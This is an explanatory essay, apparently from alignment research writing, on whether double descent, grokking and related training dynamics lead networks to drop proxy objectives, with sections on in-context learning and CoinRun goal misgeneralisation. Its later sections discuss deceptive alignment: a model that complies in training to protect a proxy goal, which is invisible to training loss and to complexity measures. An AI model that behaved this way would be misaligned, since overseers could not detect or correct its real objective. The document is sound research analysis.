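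If that prior favours simplicity, a larger model that fits the data perfectly should be simpler than a smaller one that also does. By "simpler", Hubinger means lower in "essential complexity", which somehow leaves out the noise in a network's weights, though he doesn't say how to measure it. This can't be the number of parameters, since the larger model has more of them. It also differs from *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reproduces something, because such a program would have to reproduce the noise, and the weights contain a lot of it. When Matthew Barnett asked whether a person's concept of a dog should therefore be simpler than an image classifier's, Hubinger answered that the comparison holds only for a fixed dataset. A brain has learned from far more data, so its concept is probably more complicated.

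He also offers a small model of double descent, in which the set of hypotheses within reach grows during training and the training process picks the most probable of them given the data at each step. At first it finds hypotheses with increasing likelihood, which he calls *likelihood descent*. Near the threshold it starts to fit noise. After that, several hypotheses fit equally well, so it moves to those with a higher prior, which he calls *prior descent*.

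In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Hubinger applied this to training time. If training stops as soon as it reaches zero error, it yields the first model that fits, but longer training can select the simplest one. He therefore expects more training compute to make learned optimisers more likely. He compared an optimiser with a table that lists the right action for every situation. The table is faster to use but takes far more space to write down, so it is favoured by a bias towards speed, and the optimiser by a bias towards short descriptions.

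### The stronger analogy

Hubinger does not in either post draw the more hopeful analogy, in which the model pursues a proxy around the peak in test error and comes to pursue the base objective during the second descent. In the interview, he says that proxies come first and that the model then becomes internally, corrigibly or deceptively aligned, but he presents this separately from double descent and expects deception to be the most common result.

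Filan asked whether more capable models trained on richer data should be less likely to learn the wrong objective, since such data would contain more of the unusual cases where a proxy and the base objective disagree. Hubinger answered that a proxy can survive even then. Developers often stop training before a model fits all of its data, and training may still favour a simple proxy that gets a few cases wrong over a complicated objective that gets them all right.

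In a later forum discussion, a commenter suggested that a large, well-regularised network with enough data would grok the data and generalise perfectly, so it would hardly matter whether the network contained a misaligned optimiser. A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper on learned optimisation replied that a model can perform perfectly on any training data that people can generate and still behave catastrophically elsewhere. The commenter then clarified that the claim applied only to new data of the same kind. A reader of Hubinger's first post drew the opposite conclusion, that double descent reveals a simplicity bias which might encourage deception. None of them argued that a second descent produces robust alignment, so that stronger analogy is better treated as a conjecture than as anyone's stated position.

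To test the conjecture, one has to know what it predicts. Double descent has three versions, depending on what the experimenter increases, and each has a counterpart for objectives:

| What increases | Measured in double descent | To be measured for objectives | Prediction of the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Test error of separate models trained on the same data | What each model pursues when the proxy and the base objective disagree | Models near the threshold pursue proxies, and much larger ones pursue the base objective |
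| Training time | Test error of one model at successive points in training | What that model pursues in such cases at each point | The model picks up a proxy, fits its data, and later drops the proxy |
| Amount of data | Test error of models of one size trained on different amounts of data | What each of those models pursues in such cases | Near the threshold, extra data can make a model more likely to pursue a proxy |

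The hypothesis of a proxy-aligned phase is about a single model changing its objective, and only the training-time version describes that. A result for model size would compare different models, and the larger ones might never have had the proxy.

The hypothesis also does not quite match the pattern of double descent, in which a model does fairly well, then worse, then well again. The hypothesis does not include an early period in which the model pursues the base objective before losing it. Grokking resembles the hypothesis more closely, because the early solution in grokking never generalises well.

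### Why test error can miss a change of objective

If the proxy and the base objective agree in every case of the kind seen in training, replacing the proxy with the base objective cannot lower a competent model's test error. If they disagree in one case in a thousand, the replacement can lower test error by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is far smaller than the peaks in the double descent experiments.

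Test error can also fall a long way with no change in the objective. Take the agent that learned to reach red things in mazes where every door was red. Suppose it first memorised routes through the training mazes, then learned with more training to find its way through any maze. Its test error would drop sharply, perhaps after a peak, but it would still head for red things. In a maze with blue doors, it would now be better at reaching the wrong target. A second descent in test error could therefore make goal misgeneralisation more serious.

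*Explaining inner alignment to myself* describes inner misalignment as poor generalisation in the learning of goals. This is reasonable, but it concerns generalisation across a distribution shift, which test error does not measure. The analogy with double descent is tempting partly because "generalisation" also refers to what test error does measure, which is performance on new cases of a familiar kind. Good performance on such cases is no evidence about goals unless there is some reason to think that the easier objective to learn is also the right one.

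### How much evidence would remove a proxy?

We can use Hubinger's Bayesian picture to calculate roughly when a training process should prefer the base objective, though the calculation is only illustrative and doesn't model any real network. If the base objective takes $k$ more bits to describe than the proxy, and each extra bit halves the prior, then the proxy is $2^k$ times more probable before any data arrive.

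Now suppose there are $n$ training examples and that the two objectives disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. On each of those, the base objective gives the recorded answer a probability $2^c$ times higher than the proxy does, which counts as $c$ bits of evidence. The other examples count for nothing, since both objectives predict them equally well. Taking logarithms to base 2, the odds in favour of the base objective are

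$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{base}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{proxy}\mid\text{data})} = n\varepsilon c - k,$$

so the evidence favours the base objective only when $n\varepsilon c > k$. With $k = 100$ and $c = 5$, the number of examples at which the two draw level is:

| Share of examples on which they disagree | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 200 |
| 1% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 200,000 |
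| None | No number is enough |

Every row except the last requires twenty disagreements. More data helps only if the model meets more of these informative cases. In the last row, the proxy remains $2^{100}$ times more probable however much data the developers collect.

This also shows what Hubinger meant in his answer to Filan. In the third row, with fewer than 20,000 examples, the proxy makes mistakes in training but still scores better than the base objective, because the penalty for those mistakes is smaller than the penalty for the base objective's extra length.

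The calculation partly supports the hypothesis of a proxy-aligned phase. If training works through fresh data and some of it is informative, a simple proxy should be favoured at first and the base objective later. But this change does not depend on an interpolation threshold, and there is no peak. More informative examples always help the base objective on average, whereas in the data version of double descent they sometimes do harm.

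Noisy labels pull the two even further apart. In a task with two possible answers, suppose that a fraction $\delta$ of the recorded answers is wrong and that both objectives allow for this. Each disagreement is then worth on average

$$c = (1-2\delta)\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

bits. With 2.5% of the answers wrong, $c$ is about 5. With 20% wrong, the noise level that Nakkiran and colleagues often used to bring out double descent, it is 1.2, and the third row of the table rises from 20,000 examples to about 83,000. The conditions that make a second descent easiest to see are also ones in which a proxy survives for longer.

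Making the model larger or training it longer on the same examples does not increase $n$ or $\varepsilon$. Shah similarly argued, in reply to Hubinger, that more data should reduce the influence of inductive biases if model size is fixed, while a larger model should increase it if the dataset is fixed. In the second case, the same information has to pick out one model from more candidates. The second descent in size or training time therefore relies on the prior, which in this example favours the proxy.

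### When simplicity works against the proxy

That conclusion changes if training forces the model to get every example right. A plain proxy would fail on the examples where it disagrees with the base objective, so it would need a list of exceptions. With 20,000 examples and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, there are 20 exceptions. Picking out one example from 20,000 takes about 14.3 bits, so the list adds roughly 286 bits to the proxy, or about 225 if it ignores the order of the exceptions. The base objective needs no list and only 100 bits more than the plain proxy, so it is now simpler than the proxy with its list, and a bias towards simplicity would favour it.

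Here the analogy with double descent does work. A model near the threshold might barely have room to store the proxy and its exceptions. With more parameters or more training, it could reach the shorter solution, just as the networks in the grokking experiments replaced memorised answers with a general rule. Test error would barely change, but the objective would improve as the hopeful version predicts.

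This case is narrow, though. The model has to fit nearly all its data, and the data have to include disagreements between the proxy and the base objective. Without them, the list of exceptions is empty and the proxy stays 100 bits shorter. The exceptions also have to be hard to summarise. Suppose that all 20 come from rooms with potted plants, where the dust-collecting robot would otherwise collect the soil. A clause excluding the plants might take 30 bits. The amended proxy is then 70 bits shorter than the base objective and makes no errors in training, so simplicity favours this better proxy over the base objective, even though the robot may still empty a sandpit.

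Whether $k$ is positive depends on what the model already contains. If a language model has learned from its training text what its developers want, as Wheaton expects, an objective that refers to that knowledge may be short, perhaps shorter than any proxy. The bias towards simplicity would then favour the base objective from the beginning, without a proxy-aligned phase. But references to similar concepts may also be short. In a separate forum debate, a commenter argued that a good predictor of human text would have many concepts of what various groups say about values, and that if the training signal comes from what people say, one of these would match it better than human values themselves. More data about what people say would then strengthen the wrong concept.

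In the AXRP interview, Filan raised a further difficulty using an analogy with evolution. A person might be born with a concern for spreading their genes, together with instructions that pain and hunger are bad for that purpose. This takes longer to specify than the instructions alone. Until the person is clever enough to reason from genes to actions, they act on the instructions, and the concern has no effect on their behaviour. Filan suggested that it might drift at random or disappear, and Hubinger agreed. A base objective that arrived early could thus be lost before the model was able to use it. Under a simplicity bias, this happens even if the training data contain no evidence against the objective.

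### Does the prior wait until the data are fitted?

Prior descent requires the preference for simple models to have its main effect late in training. Shah objected in the comments on Hubinger's first post that whatever leads gradient descent to better models should operate throughout training, so it should have been moving the model towards good solutions well before the threshold. Weight decay, for instance, is part of the loss from the first step.

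Hubinger answered that the range of models within reach grows with every training step. Only a few of them have zero training error at the threshold, but many do later. He added that machine learning gives the likelihood too much weight and uses its biases "only as a tiebreaker", so the biases have little effect when few models fit the data equally well. Shah replied that this would explain double descent if it were true, but that regularisation isn't a tiebreaker when it is in the loss throughout training. Shah also asked how training could delay the bias's effect if the bias came from somewhere else. Another commenter pointed to a published plot showing double descent without regularisation, which supports a bias from elsewhere but doesn't explain the delay.

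Shah later accepted a version of the argument for linear regression, which covers double descent in model size and amount of data. To explain double descent over training time, the network would have to memorise the noise in one way and then shift to a better way of memorising it, which Shah found "rather implausible".

Later experiments suggest that each of them was partly right. Something like the rearrangement that Shah thought implausible does occur in grokking, where weight decay acts from the start but takes a long time to move the network from memorised answers to a rule. A bias can therefore be present throughout training but have a visible effect only late, because it is weak compared with the initial effect of the training errors. But Heckel and Yilmaz obtained double descent over training time in a regression with many more examples than inputs. That problem has a single best fit,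 so there were no equally good fits to choose between. Their second descent came from a feature that the model learned slowly, which prior descent can't explain.

Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about the Bayesian version. Shah noted that a Bayesian who picks the most probable hypothesis uses the prior from the first example onwards, so the first stage should optimise likelihood and prior together. If the prior is strict enough, the Bayesian may never choose a hypothesis that memorises the noise. Double descent would then appear mainly when the best hypothesis had been missing from the set under consideration. Hubinger said that this was exactly what he had in mind, and that real training probably gives the prior less weight than a Bayesian would. Shah agreed that it might, but said that a prior with no effect until the data are fitted "itself needs explaining".

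Polson and Sokolov's Bayesian account, which Chicago Booth describes, shows how a prior can act earlier. They compare models by *marginal likelihood*, the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over all its possible parameter values. A cubic curve spreads its probability over many more combinations of parameters than a straight line does, so marginal likelihood automatically penalises its complexity, even before it fits the data perfectly. Wilson's soft inductive bias likewise trades simplicity against fit at every stage.

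Another commenter, FactorialCode, asked whether double descent would still appear if one averaged the predictions of all plausible models instead of using the single model that gradient descent finds. Experiments with such averages have since found that the peak in test error largely disappears. This suggests that the peak comes from relying on one fit, and that an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't get worse before getting better. A commenter who had been unsure about both of Hubinger's posts later preferred a bias-variance explanation of double descent, and guessed that Hubinger's arguments would fail if restated in those terms.

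### Models that stop before the second descent

A commenter called samsamoa objected that double descent appears only when people train for far longer than they need to, and that with early stopping, performance improves steadily as models and datasets grow. Hubinger accepted that early stopping would remove the peak but stood by the broader lesson that larger models do better partly because their inductive biases are better. Samsamoa didn't dispute that both factors matter, only that one takes over from the other at a sharp boundary. Samsamoa thought both improve performance together across the whole range of sizes.

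The experiments mostly support samsamoa's claim about the peak, though Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception on CIFAR-100. Early stopping also matters for objectives, because developers choose when to stop by watching the error on held-out data like the training data, which reveals little or nothing about the model's objective. If a model were going to replace its proxy late in training, they could easily stop before it did and never find out.

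The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, still underfitted its data, and Shah expected powerful systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their training data. What happens past the interpolation threshold would then be irrelevant to them. Shah also thought the case for learned optimisers should not depend on what happens past the threshold, because humans are "underparameterized" in the same sense and still count as an example of a learned optimiser.

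Hubinger gives a partial answer in his second post, arguing that inductive biases matter on both sides of the threshold and are weakest at the threshold itself. A model that has taken few training steps has learned little from its data, so it still reflects its starting point and whatever is easy to reach from there. In the interview he acknowledged that developers generally don't train models far past convergence, and added that the biases of early stopping may differ from those of long training.

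This defends the claim that inductive biases matter, which was Hubinger's main concern. It does not support the hopeful analogy, because a model that never fits its data has no second descent during which it could drop a proxy. Shah's description still holds for most language-model pre-training, but less well for fine-tuning on a small set of examples, which a large model can fit completely.

### Two meanings of simplicity

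Even if double descent reveals a preference for simple models, that preference may be for the wrong kind of simplicity. John Maxwell pointed out under the second post that people in machine learning use the word both for smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output, and for having a short description. A tall square wave, which jumps back and forth between two values, is easy to describe but not smooth. Weight decay makes a model smoother without shortening its description, while rounding its weights to fewer digits shortens the description without making the model smoother.

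The argument for learned optimisers relies on a preference for short descriptions, because search compresses many separate responses into one procedure. The experiments on double descent mostly support a preference for smoothness. Belkin and colleagues, for example, measured the size of the weights and found that larger models fitted smoother curves. Maxwell added that even if smooth functions tend to be compressible, as optimisers are, it doesn't follow that gradient descent will find optimisers, just as a cat isn't likely to be a dog merely because both are mammals.

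Filan asked Hubinger much the same question in the interview, namely in what "languages" optimisers are simple, and whether the size of a network's weights was one of them. Hubinger said he didn't know. He mentioned theoretical work connecting the functions that random networks tend to compute with Kolmogorov complexity, and evidence that gradient descent favours broad regions of low loss, which seem to correspond to simple functions. He considered this suggestive, but said nobody understood the biases well enough to get strong results.

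Another problem is that a search procedure that is short as a computer program may take many weights to store in a network. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* later pointed out that optimisation algorithms are short because they repeat the same steps in a loop. A basic network uses each weight once per input, so every round of the loop needs its own weights, which gradient descent has to build separately. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but in parallel, without feeding the result of one application into the next. The exceptions are recurrent networks, which do feed their results back, and, to some extent, language models that write out their reasoning, since they read each word they have written before producing the next.

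For proxies, this means that even the sign of $k$ in the calculation above is uncertain. "Reach a door" is shorter in English than "reach something red", but that is little guide to which takes smaller weights or gives a smoother function in a particular network. Double descent experiments cannot settle this, because they compare functions that fit the same labels and do not include two candidate objectives. A useful experiment would train networks on data that two rules explain equally well, then test them on cases where the rules give different answers.

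### A second improvement could be deceptive

If such a test did show a late improvement, with a model no longer following its proxy in cases where it previously had, the model might have become robustly aligned. Or it might have worked out what the test rewarded and begun to comply in order to protect its proxy. A competent deceptive model gives the same answers in training as a model with the base objective, so the calculation's $\varepsilon$ is zero between the two and no amount of training data can distinguish them.

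A proxy-aligned model could make mistakes, then stop making them as it understood its situation better, while still pursuing its proxy objective. Its behaviour would then follow the same curve that the hopeful analogy predicts. More unusual test cases would help distinguish it from a model that had adopted the base objective only if it treated them as real opportunities to pursue its own objective. Otherwise, telling the two models apart would require evidence from inside the network about why the behaviour had improved.

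## Do networks replace early, simple rules with better ones?

Researchers can save copies of a small network throughout training and test which rule each copy follows. Image classifiers start with crude rules, and better rules later take over where the two disagree. This fits the hypothesis of a proxy-aligned phase, except that the crude rules made mistakes in training, which a proxy need not do. Small transformers are less encouraging, because they can learn a general strategy first and then replace it with one that works only on familiar material.

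### Simple statistics come first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They trained networks on two-way choices, such as telling photographs of animals from photographs of objects. Comparing accuracy would not have been enough, because two classifiers can be right equally often about different images. Instead they measured

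$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L)$$

Here $I(F;Y)$ is the information, in bits, that the network's answers $F$ give about the true labels $Y$. The term after the minus sign is the information $F$ adds about $Y$ when the linear classifier's answers $L$ are already known. The difference is the part of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for.

Early in training, a linear classifier accounted for nearly all of the network's performance, until the network did about as well as the linear classifier. At that point in one CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance. A classifier with the same accuracy but randomly placed mistakes would have accounted for 31%. Networks with two, four and six layers then accounted for the progress of an 18-layer network, and the deeper ones did so for longer, though the phases were less distinct.

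Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, instead altered the training data, making imitations of CIFAR-10 that kept only some of its statistics. In the crudest, each class matched the real images in the average value of every pixel and in the covariances (how pairs of pixels vary together), but the images were otherwise random noise. They made two more realistic imitations with image generators. They then trained a ResNet18 on each imitation and on the real photographs, starting from the same weights each time, and tested every trained network on real photographs.

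For about 50 steps, the network trained on noise did as well as the one trained on photographs, so in those steps the photographs improved accuracy no more than their averages and covariances alone would have. Networks trained on images from the two generators matched the photograph-trained network for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A network already trained on a much larger image collection learned in the same order, so random starting weights can't fully explain that order.

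Refinetti and colleagues worked out the stages mathematically for a single artificial neuron. If $m$ is the difference between the average inputs of two classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, the neuron's weights first point along $m$ and then turn towards $\Sigma^{-1}m$. Suppose two unrelated inputs separate the classes by the same average amount, but one has four times the variance. The neuron first weights them equally, then gives the noisier one a quarter of the other's weight. Finer statistics of the inputs later turn the weights further. The neuron's rule therefore uses more information about the inputs as training continues, but it doesn't become a more complicated kind of function, because the boundary between the classes stays a straight line.

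### Does the early rule survive?

The single neuron has only one set of weights, so a better rule has to replace the old one, whereas a large network has room for both. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the linear classifier's contribution stayed level even after the network fitted all its training data, and concluded that the network retains the simple rule.

However, their measure can't distinguish whether the network keeps a rule or replaces it. Suppose the linear classifier gets 75% of the answers right when the two labels are equally common. Its answers carry about 0.19 bits of information about the label. If the network later gets every label right by a completely different method, its answers carry 1 bit, of which 0.81 bits are not in the linear classifier's answers. The difference is again 0.19 bits, so a constant contribution shows that the network still gets right what the linear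 classifier got right, but the network may no longer use the same rule.

A better test needs images on which the early rule and the later one disagree. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) made such images for *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real images, then gave test images from one class the averages and covariances of another, changing each image as little as possible. For example, an altered photograph of a truck might have the statistics of bird photographs. A network that ignored the change would almost never answer "bird", and one that guessed at random would answer it 10% of the time. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network chose the class that matched the new statistics more than 40% of the time. With further training, the networks became less sensitive to these simple statistics.

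Belrose and colleagues also generated images that matched the simple statistics of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, some networks classified the crudest of these images better than they classified real ones. They later lost much of this ability, except on simple datasets such as handwritten digits, where averages and covariances are enough to produce a recognisable digit.

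In these image classifiers, the early rule stopped determining the answer, although the network may still have computed it somewhere. A rule based on averages and covariances misclassifies many of the training photographs, and gradient descent could correct those errors by reducing the rule's influence. A proxy like the red-seeking agent's, which caused no mistakes in training, would leave no such errors to correct.

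Language models also start with simple statistics, but their later training is more complicated. Belrose and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on text generated only from how often each token follows another. The loss on this text fell until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again, a pattern they call double descent. They think the second fall comes from *in-context learning*, where a model uses earlier parts of its input to improve its predictions without changing its parameters. For instance, a model could use the first few hundred tokens to identify what sort of odd text it has been given.

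The evidence for this is a correlation. In the largest model, the second descent happened at about the stage of training when the loss began to fall from the start of a passage to its end. If the explanation is right, the model regained its early performance by a new method. Some of the smaller models later got worse again.

### Transformers that fit a model as they read

In-context learning is also the closest thing to a learned optimiser that anyone has examined in detail. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to continue sequences of lists of numbers. In the simplest version, each list was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so to do well a transformer had to infer the matrix from the earlier lists instead of memorising one.

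A statistician would do this by choosing the matrix $\Phi$ that best predicts each past item $s_{i+1}$ from the one before it, which means minimising

$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2$$

Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a trained transformer does the same by gradient descent while making a single prediction. The matrix $\Phi$ would exist only in the network's temporary activations, and its trained parameters would stay fixed.

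They first proved that this is possible. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, compares a *query* from the current item with a *key* from each earlier item, then adds up the earlier items' *values*, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose each key is an earlier item $s_i$ and its value is the item that came next, $s_{i+1}$. In a simplified form called linear attention, the layer's prediction is

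$$\eta\sum_i s_{i+1}\,(s_i\cdot s_t)$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. One step of gradient descent on $L_t$, starting from $\Phi = 0$ with step size $\eta$, gives $\Phi = \eta\sum_i s_{i+1}s_i^{\top}$. Multiplying this by the current item $s_t$ produces exactly the same prediction.

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is twice the one before. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2 and 4 as the current item, the layer gives the value 2 a weight of $1\times4=4$ and the value 4 a weight of $2\times4=8$, so it predicts $0.2\times(4\times2+8\times4)=8$. One step of gradient descent moves $\Phi$ from 0 to $0.2\times(1\times2+2\times4)=2$ and also predicts $2\times4=8$. For the sequence 1, 3, 9, the same step size gives a multiplier of 6 instead of 3. One step is therefore crude, and more layers can improve on it by rescaling the problem before taking the step.

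Von Oswald and colleagues then looked for this procedure in networks that had learned for themselves:

| Trained network | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of linear attention | Its weights and predictions, against one gradient step with a tuned step size and starting matrix | Nearly exact match |
| Several layers of linear attention | The network, against a version with 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200 | Almost no loss of accuracy |
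| Standard transformers with 3 and 7 attention layers | Prediction error, against 3 and 7 steps of an improved algorithm | Almost the same error at every length tested |

The one-layer result is the strongest, because the predicted pattern is visible in the weights. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. The researchers could read the previous item from the first layer's output, as the method requires, and could read the next item more accurately from each deeper layer. They tuned the comparison algorithm to predict well, not to match the transformer, so the close match in errors is informative, although another algorithm could have similar errors.

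These networks are optimisers in a limited sense. They improve an internal model by a definite criterion, its fit to the sequence, but they do not plan or choose actions. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training a one-layer linear transformer produces this kind of optimiser if the data meet a certain condition. When the condition fails, the trained network generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

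Even here, a network can competently optimise an internal objective that suited the training data but does not suit a new task. In one harmless case, von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers a new kind of sequence, in which inputs alternated with labels ($x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$). The transformers had learned to treat every neighbouring pair as an example of the rule, which was correct in training. In the new sequences, this meant that they also used each label to predict the next input, although the two were unrelated. They still learned from the examples, but less well than they could have. Training a special separator token to go between the examples improved their performance considerably.

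### A general strategy that fades

Because every sequence had a new matrix, memorising could not work as well as the general method. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a task that either method could solve. Each training sequence had eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the transformer to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the transformer could find a match and copy its label. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could instead memorise it.

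To find out which strategy a checkpoint used, the researchers replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence. Labels remembered from training were then useless, so a model could beat guessing only by copying labels from the context. Accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined as training continued, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the peak, when the ability to learn from context still looked permanent.

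Singh and colleagues call this, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the more general solution comes first. Deeper networks also lost the ability. Using more characters or wider layers slowed the decline. Moderate weight decay seemed to prevent it, which suggests that copying from context needs smaller weights than remembering thousands of labels. With too much weight decay, however, the ability faded again.

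They did not test large language models, whose training text has several features that delayed the fading. But a developer who watched only the training loss would not notice such a change, because the loss improves throughout.

### Strategies that compete and cooperate

If remembering wins in the end, it is odd that copying from context appears at all. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer with only two labelled images in each sequence. The strategy that won was a hybrid, in which the transformer remembered each character's label but could use it only when that label appeared in the sequence.

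To compare the strategies directly, they swapped the two labels, so that a transformer that matches images would give the swapped label and one that relies on memory would give the original. The transformer mostly followed the swapped labels early in training and the original ones by the end. Both strategies were present in between, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

The two strategies share the second layer, which picks out a label in the sequence and copies it to the output, but they use the first layer differently. At first, the first layer attaches information about the preceding image to each label, so the second layer can find the label of the matching image. Later, the first layer processes each label on its own, and the second layer finds the label that the transformer has memorised for the character being classified. When the researchers put the final second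 layer into earlier checkpoints, the checkpoints' behaviour hardly changed. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the strategy stopped changing.

Sharing a layer also helps the general strategy, matching, get started. On data that only matching could solve, the transformer made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a transformer that had come to rely on memory. But if the memory strategy fully formed first, matching never appeared, even on data that allowed both.

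Their mathematical model of this has four lists of numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with target values marked by stars:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all its parts do. Matching needs $a$, memory needs $d$, and both need $b$ and $c$. The small constant $\mu$ prevents matching from bringing the loss to zero by itself. The last term makes the strategies compete by penalising a network that has both $a$ and $d$. In the simulation, $d$ had 160 entries and $a$ had 20, so $d$ took longer to learn. Matching improved first, then disappeared as $d$ approached its target.

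With no handicap ($\mu = 0$), the faster strategy is never replaced. In the real task, the handicap seemed to come from having to match two different drawings of the same character. The researchers therefore put an exact copy of the final image among the labelled ones, and matching persisted in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one. This is good evidence for the model, because the model led them to a change in the data that kept the general strategy.

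A network can therefore learn a general method that solves its training task, then replace it with a narrower one that fits slightly better. A model that acquired the base objective early could lose it in the same way if some proxy later earned a slightly higher score. However, the experiments show only that methods can change in this way. Both methods are ways of giving the right label, so the switch is not a change of objective in the sense of the proxy-alignment hypothesis.

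### Loss against complexity

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found a similar reversal in transformers that predicted labels generated by a hidden linear rule. Each training sequence used one rule from a fixed set of $M$. A transformer could estimate the rule by *ridge regression*, a general method that fits the examples while keeping the regression weights small. Or it could identify which of the $M$ rules the sequence used, which is more accurate on training sequences but fails on a new rule.

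| Rules in the stock | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to recognising the training rules |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then to recognising the training rules |
| 182 or 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, and stayed there |

Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models such as neural networks, where many different parameter settings can give the same behaviour. With $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

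$$n\,\ell + \lambda\log n$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The cost of a poor fit grows faster than the cost of complexity, so a simple, slightly inaccurate solution can win at first and lose later. Suppose ridge regression has a loss higher by 0.01 and a coefficient lower by 20. The preference switches at about 20,000 examples. If the gap in loss is only 0.001, it switches at about 250,000. A larger stock of rules makes the gap smaller, which fits the longer stay near ridge regression. With no gap at all, as for a proxy that never disagrees with the base objective in training, the preference never switches.

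The local learning coefficient describes how the loss behaves around a trained network's parameters $w^*$. Researchers estimate it by moving the parameters slightly at random, favouring moves that keep the loss low, and measuring the average increase:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In the simple case where each parameter affects the loss separately, a parameter adds ½ to the coefficient if the loss rises with the square of its displacement, ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the parameter does not affect the loss. The coefficient is therefore a count of parameters that gives less weight to those that can change with little increase in loss.

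Carroll and colleagues' estimates mostly fitted the explanation. The coefficient for recognising the training rules rose with the size of the stock, and it overtook the coefficient for ridge regression at about the stock size where ridge regression began to appear as a temporary phase. But it stopped rising beyond a stock of 32 rules, which they had not expected. The theory also implies that with any finite stock the transformer should eventually stop using ridge regression, yet with 362 rules or more it never did. They do not know whether longer training or a larger network would change that. Gradient descent is also not Bayesian inference, and the number of examples in the formula is not the number of training steps.

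*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks the coefficient and the network's structure and behaviour throughout training in two settings, and reports preliminary evidence that the three are linked. *Stagewise development* is the idea that a network passes through distinct periods in which it acquires different structures. Changes in the coefficient can help locate these periods, including the one in which small language models form the circuits that copy from context.

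The coefficient can change while the loss barely does, so it could show someone looking for a change of objective when to examine a network more closely. It can't identify the network's objective, because two objectives of equal complexity can have the same coefficient. A change in the coefficient could also come from a new skill. A fully deceptive model is an even harder case, because the parameters that encode only its objective do not affect the training loss and so add nothing to the coefficient.

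## When do game-playing agents drop a proxy goal?

Researchers can test a game-playing agent's goal directly by moving whatever earns the reward away from the place or object that has always gone with it, then watching which of the two the agent heads for. Agents often finish training with a proxy goal, but they tend to drop it if enough of their training levels penalise it. In one case, longer training on an unchanged mix of levels also removed a proxy, but some of those levels already penalised it.

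### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right beside a wall, so going to the right-hand end earned the same reward as going for the coin.

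The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It picked up some coins because they lay in its path, so the researchers measured how often an agent would hit a coin that it could not see. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, which might mean that it had some slight interest in coins.

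Later experiments make this doubtful. When Shah and colleagues repeated the study, their agent earned almost the same average reward over 1,000 episodes whether or not the coin was visible. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* reports that a standard agent overperformed by 3.63%, and suggests that it may only have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer will run into more coins by accident.

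The training levels varied widely in layout, which taught the agent to handle new obstacles but not to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. When it could be anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the test levels, even where it had never seen one.

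### Corners, colours and keys

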